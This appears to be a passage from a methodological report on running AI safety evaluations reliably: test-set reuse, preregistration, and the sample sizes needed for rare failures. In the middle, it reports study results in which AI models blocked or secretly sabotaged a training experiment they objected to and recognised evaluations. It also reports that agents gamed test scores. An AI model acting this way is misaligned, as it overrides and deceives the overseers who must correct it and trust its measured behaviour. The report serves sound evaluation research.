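Worst-case theory suggests that repeated use should have made popular benchmarks useless long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

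The models with the highest original scores lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. If overfitting had caused these drops, later models should have lost more, because their developers had more old results to learn from. Each extra point on an original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, they reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

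*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which is used for scoring during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. Public and private scores usually agreed closely, even though some competitions received up to 35,000 submissions.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One had split its data unevenly, three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 cases, and one had about 4,000 cases from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as examples of overfitting from reuse, partly because small sets give noisy scores. They suggested 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against such overfitting.

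The results were good partly because the models resembled one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Chance raises or lowers the test scores of similar models mostly together, so picking the highest score inflates the result less. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder.

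### Small tests of low failure rates

Some of this reassurance also applies to safety campaigns. Versions in one campaign usually share a starting model and most of their training data, so their answers should be similar. If the developer sees only total scores on thousands of prompts, moderate reuse of the test set will probably do little harm.

A test set of a few hundred prompts supports less reuse than a large benchmark. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could measure over 257,000 models to within one point, if researchers had chosen all the models in advance. With 200 prompts, even one score has a standard error of about two points. A small set of failures is also easier to train against. An image classifier with 76% accuracy gets 12,000 of the ImageNet images wrong, too many for anyone to fix one by one, but a safety developer with 16 failures can easily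 write training examples for each.

Kaggle contestants also never saw the correct answers, whereas safety developers often read the failing outputs. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents hardly overfitted when they received only scores. When the agents could see the test items and were told to maximise the score at all costs, their scores were inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

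The image studies also mainly show that rankings hold up on new data, while many safety claims are that an error rate is below some bound. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place on the new test, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A developer who had claimed an error rate below 2% would have been wrong on the new images, even without any overfitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety classifiers did much worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones, but the intent behind the new prompts was also better disguised, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

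### Rules for a long campaign

A developer with 2,000 unused prompts and ten planned rounds could test each version on 200 fresh prompts, or test every version on all 2,000 and reveal only whether it passed. If the null hypothesis is an 8% failure rate and the chance of any false pass across the ten rounds is limited to 5%, a version that fails 4% of the time would pass a fresh test about 31% of the time, but would almost always pass the larger one. Reusing the prompts therefore gives much more statistical power, but requires judging ten times as many answers. Fresh prompts are better when the developer needs to read the failures, and each used batch can then join the development set.

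A limit on the number of tests has to cover everyone who shares results. In competitions, people can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams in one company create the same problem when they use the same safety test and share results.

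If many prompts come from the same template, the developer can hold out whole scenarios, languages or formats, such as every test in which the model has access to email. Holding out random prompts is not enough in that case. A random split would not have revealed the problem in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with MuSR, the reasoning benchmark. As with the competition that used data from seven people, 4,000 prompts built from seven scenarios provide little evidence about an eighth.

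A custodian outside the training team can keep the prompts, run the tests and return only the agreed result. Bertran and colleagues enforced this separation in software by keeping the test items out of the agents' workspace. The agents could reach them only through a program that returned the permitted feedback. The custodian also has to keep the prompts out of future pretraining data, because a model that has memorised them bypasses all these limits.

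Bertran and colleagues also suggest a way to detect leaks. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 128 tokens, but no access to the test. If the fresh agent's model scored clearly worse than the original, they suspected overfitting. This check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the 64 others. In a safety campaign, a second team could retrain from a short description of the method and see whether their model's failure rate was as low as the original's.

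The developer should decide in advance when to retire a set. Sensible triggers include:

- someone who designs the training data has read the prompts or the failing answers;
- the campaign has used up the planned number of tests;
- the prompts, or close imitations of them, have appeared in public or in training data.

Scenarios can also stop being informative once new models no longer fail them. After Anthropic had greatly reduced misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one new scenario, an AI agent works on a training experiment that it has objected to on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the blackmail-style tests, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

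This behaviour is less serious than blackmail, and the researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on that model. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 22% to 61%. Still, the old score did not predict the new behaviour.

### What developers disclose

Readers need to know how developers used a test before they can interpret its score. For example, because Anthropic disclosed how closely the Claude Sonnet 4.5 honeypots resembled its training data, readers can treat the model's perfect score as a result on a development set. For any alignment test, readers also need to know how many model versions were tested, what feedback the training team received, and whether anyone on that team read the failures.

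Even a test set that no developer has touched can give a misleading score if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the training-experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test did not clearly make it behave better. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs where the model had not mentioned a test, but they caution that a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

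## Writing the final test plan in advance

Readers usually have to take a developer's word for how it used a test. A preregistration, which is a time-stamped test plan that the developer fixes before any results exist, gives them something to check. Medicine and psychology have used such plans for years, but Gringras, who registered the scaffolding study described earlier, calls them "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

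The plan only has to specify the final test, so the rest of the campaign can stay exploratory. Until that test, the developer can read failures, follow hunches and change the training data, because results from this period won't be used to support the published claim.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part plan for machine learning. Before training, researchers write down their question, the source of the test data and how they will measure success. After choosing a model, but before evaluating it on the test set, they add the model's details, say whether they have already used the test data, and list any changes to the first part.

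Writing the question down early discourages researchers from drifting towards an easier one. In one of Hofman and colleagues' examples, a model could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten re-posts, but a model of the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result and drop the second. In a safety campaign, the developer would define a failure and the population of prompts before the first round of fine-tuning. After the last round, the developer would name the version to be tested.

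### A plan for the running example

Suppose the developer has trained twelve versions and believes that the twelfth fails on about 3% of prompts. The developer wants to claim that its failure rate is below 5%.

| Item | What the plan says | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 12, identified by a hash of its weights, with the product's system prompt and temperature | Switch to another version or setting after seeing the results |
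| Prompt source | A custodian draws prompts at random from the population in the claim, and the training team never sees them | Report only the topics that went well |
| Judge and threshold | A named judge model with fixed instructions; partial compliance counts as a failure | Relax the definition of a failure after reading the answers |
| Sample size | One answer to each of 1,000 prompts, with no look at partial results | Stop at a lucky moment, or add prompts after a near miss |
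| Pass rule | The version passes with 38 or fewer failures | Move the pass mark |
| Exclusions | The custodian re-runs server errors once; an answer that is still missing or unreadable counts as a failure | Search for faulty cases only after a bad score |
| Earlier versions | Eleven, with the number of spot checks on each | Present the winner of a long search as a first attempt |
| After a fail | The developer reports the result, moves the prompts to the development set and writes a new plan for the next version | Repeat the test until the version passes |

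A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so readers can check that the developer tested the version named in the plan.

A version with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this test about 4% of the time. With a true rate of 4%, it would pass only about 41% of the time, and with 3%, about 94% of the time. A developer who expects a rate closer to 4% needs more prompts and should calculate how many before filing the plan.

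Exclusion rules can decide a result. *IatroBench* (2026), a registered study of whether language models withhold medical help, predicted that each of six models would exceed a set level of harm from omissions. The plan excluded empty answers and averaged the scores within each scenario. Under that rule, the prediction held for five models, but the result for GPT-5.2 was not significant (p = 0.08). The researchers instead analysed individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score of 4. Either treatment is defensible, since an empty answer leaves a patient without help. The researchers published the registered result beside their own, so readers can see that the choice mattered.

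The number of earlier versions helps readers judge how likely a bad version was to reach the final test, but it does not affect the pass rule, because testing on fresh prompts avoids the winner's curse. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, went further by limiting the number of system changes in advance and recording every failed attempt.

### After a failed final test

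Suppose version 12 fails on 45 of the 1,000 prompts. The developer reads the failures and retrains, which fixes the responses to 20 of those prompts and changes nothing else. The new version fails on 25 of the same 1,000 prompts and passes easily, but its failure rate on fresh prompts is about the same as version 12's.

Hofman and colleagues describe a researcher who gets a disappointing test score, adds a standard protection against overfitting and tests again on the same data. The new score is biased even if the protection helps, because the researcher would have stopped if the first score had been good.

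Testing version 12 again without retraining would only give it another chance to pass by luck. The developer can reuse the prompts only if the original plan allowed it, limited feedback to pass or fail, and divided the error allowance across the tests.

Running more than one final test requires a stricter limit on failures, even if each test uses fresh prompts. If a developer tests two versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and allows 38 failures per test, there is almost a 9% chance that at least one will pass. Allowing only 36 failures per test keeps this chance below 5%, but it also means that a version with a 3% failure rate passes a given test about 88% of the time instead of 94%.

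### Vague plans

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students listed options instead of choosing one. One wanted to register two different kinds of prediction, and others had not decided how to fill in missing answers. The researchers had to remind several of them to commit before training. One student later preferred a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one.

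The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Half described steps that would reuse the test data, such as changing the model's settings and testing again, even though the researchers had just explained the plan's purpose. Five of the six still saw value in the plan.

Six students are too few to show how common these habits are, but their answers suggest that filling in a form is not enough. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the study she co-wrote, Jessica Hullman calls preregistration "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science. A safety campaign depends less on its researchers' honesty if a custodian runs the final test only once.

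A second reader can catch vague wording in a plan. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models to recognise unsafe prompts, used a second language model to check its plans against the project's files before the plans were frozen. For the plan in the table, a developer could show an outsider some invented outputs and ask whether the version passes. If the two disagree, the plan is still too vague.

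### PREP-Eval and changes to the plan

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, offer a general procedure for planning and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases:

1. **Goals:** the evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation, what they will test, what would count as success, and the resources and risks.
2. **Design:** they choose and justify the methods and specify the analysis.
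3. **Plan:** they write a project plan and register it in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection:** they run any pilot tests, then collect and clean the full data.
5. **Analysis:** they explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Review:** they draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The procedure can run in cycles. For a system that is still changing, Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests to use for tracking progress and which to save for the final model.

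They accept departures from the plan if the evaluators explain them. This makes the procedure practical, but it is lenient for a final safety test. During the analysis phase, evaluators may revise the analysis and the exclusion rules after exploring the data, as long as they document the changes. A developer could therefore follow every step and still choose the analysis that produces a pass. Readers would see the change but could not tell how the developer would have analysed different data. For a pass-or-fail claim, the developer should always report the registered result first and any other analysis after it.

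*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* is stricter. The researchers never edited a frozen plan, but recorded corrections beside it and labelled every analysis they added later as post hoc. Two of the frozen plans still open with the words "Draft, not frozen", because removing them would have changed the hash.

Carro and colleagues illustrate their procedure with five existing studies and one invented case. These examples show what the forms look like, but not whether registration improves results. For a red-teaming study of GPT-3 by Stephen Casper and colleagues, the reconstructed plan sets a target of more than 70% false statements. The target isn't a prediction, because it was written after the study had already found 74% on 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 65% to 82%, so the true rate could also be below the target.

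Carro and colleagues address the common objection that planning slows the work down. They argue that researchers would otherwise do much of the planning later, and that planning early can reveal a problem, such as too small a sample, before anyone collects the data. They agree that their procedure does not suit very short deadlines, pure exploration or routine tests with settled methods. In a safety campaign, the planning delays only the final test.

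### Cheap experiments and private peeking

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering studies that use AI agents as participants, for example in economic games. To show how much the set-up can matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

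The economist John Horton and colleagues questioned the benefit of preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages a researcher from trying hundreds of variants and reporting one. Retraining a model costs more than $1, but a safety developer can rescore stored outputs with a new judge almost for free.

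A researcher could also experiment privately and then register only the version of the study that worked. On Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and must state that data collection has not begun. They can lie on the form, but they risk being caught.

Some studies need a pilot before the researcher can settle the details. The template allows this if the researcher states in the plan how the pilot will affect the main study. For example, a researcher might commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

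Vaccaro takes seriously the worry that registration could discourage unplanned discoveries. She answers that researchers can still report them but should label them as exploratory and test them in a new registered study. If most of version 12's failures are in one language, the developer should say so, even though the plan did not mention languages. The developer should then test the model on new prompts before claiming how often it fails in that language.

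### How far registration has changed results

In a large psychology replication project, 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro cites several comparisons in which preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. In one of them, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals review and accept before the results exist.

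Medicine saw a similar change. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. The main outcome showed a significant benefit in 57% of the trials published before 2000, when the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, but in only 8% of the later trials, which had all registered that outcome in advance.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of registration. Many of the registered reports were replications, journals had promised to publish the reports whatever the results, and researchers who choose to register may be more careful. Medical treatment and trial methods also changed around 2000. However, the differences are large and in the direction one would expect if registration reduces false positives.

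*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a registered study at OpenAI, shows how a plan can limit a developer's claims. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in those replies. They used the counts to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways after release.

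The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The forecasts did beat ones based on prompts that had caused trouble before (p = 0.047), although this result would not be significant after correcting for testing both hypotheses. Without a plan, the team could have led with the more flattering comparison that its method beat the previous rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

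Williams and colleagues froze their predictions before looking at GPT-5.4's results in real use, but the predictions reflected a change they had made to the method after the model's release. They disclosed this, so readers can take it into account.

### Preregistering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. This is hard to guarantee when the data come from a language model that anyone can query at any time. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that does not exist yet. The researcher does the following:

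1. They develop the prompts and the analysis on current models.
2. They register the whole procedure, with rules for which future models qualify.
3. They run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two annotation tasks with no real effect. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. All were presumably written by people, so the researchers counted a false result if a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. A model should pick the later day about half the time, so the researchers counted a false result if it did so at least 53% of the time.

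The researchers used 20 models from four companies, with 11 configurations that varied the prompt wording, the randomness of the output and the number of items per prompt. Whenever a configuration produced a false result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model with usable output.

| Task | False results | Blocked by the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 54% to 88% |
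| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58% to 84% |

They registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced false results on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six did not do so on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the confidence interval is wide, from 49% to 97%. The registration did not list GPT-5.4, which had come out shortly before. Using the last listed model, GPT-5.3, instead would have given five out of five.

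The protection was weaker against a researcher who tried to get around it. When the researcher registered the configuration that had worked best so far, the next model still blocked at least 60% of false results. When only one company's models qualified, it blocked at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small.

The food diary results look close to what chance would produce. With 100 diaries, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration reached that level. Among combinations that followed a false result, 27% did, so a configuration that had just "worked" was hardly more likely than any other to work again. Only two of the 44 false results reached 59%, Thomas and colleagues' threshold for statistical significance. Testing the same model on a fresh set of diaries might have blocked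 about as many false results as switching to a new model.

In the peer review task, some of the bias carried over to new models. Configurations that had just produced a false result did so again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all combinations. Giving ten reviews at once produced false results on three models in a row. Testing on a new model therefore protects less against a bias that many models share.

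Thomas and colleagues also added real effects to the food diaries. The next model detected them about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model, so the method did not noticeably reduce power. The median wait for a new model was only 10.3 days. Waiting without registering would not have been enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration.

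### Testing a safety recipe on a future model

Thomas and colleagues studied data annotation, not safety training, but a developer could test a safety recipe in a similar way. The developer would freeze the training data, settings, judge and pass rule, then apply the recipe to the first suitable base model that appears afterwards. Nobody could have adjusted the recipe to suit that model, so a success would be good evidence that the recipe works beyond the models used to develop it.

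The test would need a control in which the same new model is trained without the recipe, because newer models may misbehave less anyway. It would also need several training runs with the recipe and several without it.

A failure would be harder to interpret than in the annotation study, where every effect was false and it was always good news when one disappeared. A safety recipe may have a real effect that depends on something about the old model. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gives an example, though with a prompt rather than training. Its registered follow-up tested an instruction that had made Llama use more protective language. The instruction did not reliably do so in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, and in Japanese, GPT-4o-mini used less protective language with it than without it. Chen and colleagues had more success applying their automated researchers' methods to larger models, but those models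 already existed.

Testing the recipe on a future model also cannot replace the final test of the version the developer plans to release, because a recipe that works on average may still produce a bad version. Waiting for a future model would take longer than in the annotation study if only one company's base models qualify.

### Secrecy and unpublished results

A developer may have good reasons not to publish a plan, such as keeping the test prompts out of training data. Carro and colleagues allow private registration that selected outsiders can access. The developer can also publish only a hash of the plan at first and release the plan later, so that anyone can check that the two match.

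The hash needs an independent date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan at 09:16 on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only the researchers' own private repository records the time. A reader can check that a copy of the plan is unchanged but has to trust the researchers about when they wrote it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, asks whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the evaluation was complete.

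Private plans also let developers publish selectively. If a developer secretly registers ten final tests of a version with a true failure rate of 5%, each on fresh prompts, the chance of at least one pass is about 36%. Registries offer some protection. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes its plans public.

A registry could also show which safety experiments never led to a publication. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes one linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Other researchers could then avoid repeating failed ideas. But the essay notes that much safety work is private, that a null result from a badly run experiment is weak evidence, and that reviewing takes up experts' time. Leaving dangerous research out of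 the registry could also create gaps that lead others to it.

The essay's author doubts that a full registry would be worth the cost and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. Developers can also include failed attempts in their reports on successful ones, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their first set of transcripts.

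## How many test prompts a rare failure requires

A final test of 1,000 prompts can support a claim that a version fails less than 5% of the time. But some failures are serious enough to matter even if they happen once in a thousand or ten thousand uses. Most tests of ordinary size will not find any of these, and the developer then has to work out what zero failures means.

### The rule of three

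If a version fails on a share p of prompts, it answers n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 test prompts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a version with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

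James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand drew doctors' attention to the rule in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) discusses, was a new contrast agent for medical imaging. None of the first 167 patients given it had a reaction, while about 15 in every 10,000 patients reacted to the older agent. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate, which is 12 times the older agent's rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

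*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives a limit of 10%, already close to the exact 9.5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean prompts for 95% confidence | Clean prompts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
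| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These are the smallest possible tests, and a version doesn't pass if it fails on even one prompt. A version whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-prompt test only 22% of the time. A developer can avoid this by planning a larger test that allows some failures, or by using a sequential test. The table shows fixed tests for ruling out a rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% takes about ten times as many prompts, and the rates in the last column would be a tenth as high.

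| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | True rate at which a version passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.24% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.37% |

A Bayesian can get a tighter upper limit from the same data by starting with a prior that favours low rates. But even priors meant to be neutral give different limits. After 300 prompts without a failure, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 0.99%, while Jeffreys' prior gives 0.64%. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends using real prior information instead, on the principle that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For a safety claim, this helps only if readers accept the developer's prior.

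### Comparing two versions

Showing that a rare failure has become rarer takes far more prompts than showing that it is below a limit. If two versions have failure rates p₁ and p₂, and the developer tests each on its own prompts, the number needed per version is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% then requires 3,679 prompts per version. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure, and 4,670 for a two-sided test.

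| Fall in the failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 8% to 4% | 433 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 37,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | about 371,000 |

Detecting a larger improvement takes fewer prompts, only about 830 per version for a fall from 1% to 0.1%. Giving both versions the same prompts also reduces the number needed if the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the old version alone fails on 0.6% of prompts, the new one alone on 0.1%, and both on 0.4%. The failure rates are again 1% and 0.5%, but roughly 1,700 shared prompts are enough.

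### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used safety test suites. The table shows recalculated results for the five she discusses by name. The third column is the chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% when each version answers the whole suite.

| Suite | Test cases | Power | Upper limit after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
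|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 16% | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 18% | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 20% | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 24% | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 59% | 0.14% | 12% |

Kaur estimated power by simulation and got slightly lower figures for the small suites, such as 15% for XSTest. None of the eight suites reached 80% power. Half of them did for a fall from 8% to 4%. Seven of the eight have at least 299 cases, so zero failures on any of those would rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none could rule out 0.1%.

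The comparison is only about size. XSTest's 250 cases are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures how often a model gives harmful help. Kaur also assumed the failure rates, because developers have published few reliable ones.

Kaur argues that these suites have some value. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is almost no evidence for the lower rate.

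She adds that, for rates around 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. A version with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. One failure counts against a version only when the rates being compared are much lower. For example, it favours 0.1% over 0.05% by 1.5 to 1.

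### Clean results in a long campaign

The rule of three assumes one planned test of one version. Suppose a campaign produces ten versions, each of which fails on 0.5% of prompts, and the developer tests each one on 250 fresh prompts. Each version has a 29% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one version shows no failures is 49% for two versions, 81% for five and 96.5% for ten. A developer who keeps retraining until a test shows no failures would need 3.5 versions on average, even if the retraining never changed the failure rate.

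The developer could then truthfully report "no failures in 250 prompts", although a result like this was almost certain. The usual upper limit of 1.2% is correct here, but the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence in it. If all ten versions failed at exactly that rate, there would be a 40% chance that at least one showed no failures.

With K versions to choose from, the 3 in the rule of three becomes ln(20K), which is 5.3 for ten versions and 7.6 for a hundred. If the best of ten versions has a clean result, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2.1%, not 1.2%. To rule out a 1% failure rate this way, each of the ten versions would need 528 clean prompts. It takes less testing to choose a version by any method and then run one final test on 299 new prompts.

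### Related prompts

These sample sizes assume independent prompts, but many test sets contain families of related ones, such as rewordings of one request or jailbreaks built from one template. Each extra prompt from a family adds less information than an independent prompt would.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a family are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m prompts per family, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect:

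1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 294.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much a small model's score varied.

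| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row, so a reader could not have seen the problem from the reported result. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula, 100 problems from ten templates provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones.

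Correlations vary widely between tests. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.03 within projects. At that correlation, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random tasks. Both benchmarks test ability, so neither figure necessarily applies to a safety test. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks, using a method that infers the families from the text.

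A developer can estimate ρ from earlier versions. Qiu used a small pilot to widen the intervals for the concentrated samples, and the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The pilot is especially important for rare failures, because a test in which no prompt fails provides no information about ρ, that is, about whether failures come in clusters.

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives only a rough approximation. A better calculation uses a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. The table applies this model to families of ten prompts and a true failure rate of 1%.

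| Correlation within families | Chance of a clean result on 300 prompts | Clean prompts needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 430 |
| 0.74 | 57% | about 1,630 |

In the extreme case of an adaptive attack, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has made only one independent attempt to break the model. A second attempt is independent only if the person making it starts again without knowing what happened in the first.

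A few such attempts can still be strong evidence if they separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then favours "safe" by 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly. If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed attack favours "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. The developer therefore has to try the procedure on both models known to be unsafe and acceptable ones. Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports such trials.

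### Many answers to one prompt

Developers can also enlarge a test by sampling several answers to each prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave about 225 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 to four models, including GPT-4o. At first, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. The average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures.

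The failures were concentrated in a few prompts, some of which failed all three times. If every prompt had failed equally often, only about 63% of the combinations would have had no failures. A beta-binomial model fits these two figures with a correlation of about 0.8 between answers to the same prompt.

Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

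Broadwater concludes that a test with few samples systematically underestimates the failure rate, which is true of the share of prompts that ever fail, because that share can only rise as answers accumulate. The conclusion doesn't apply to the average failure rate per answer, since even one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of it.

More answers per prompt make that average more precise, but only up to a point. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect for 100 answers per prompt is about 80, so 22,500 answers to 225 prompts give about as much precision as 280 answers to different prompts. A developer who wants the average rate will usually get a better estimate by adding new prompts than by collecting more answers to the same ones.

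Repeated answers help developers find prompts that fail intermittently. Larsen found that the majority verdict on three answers matched the majority verdict on all 20 for 95% of requests, only slightly better than a single answer. But if a prompt fails 10% of the time, three answers have only a 27% chance of including a failure, and a developer needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

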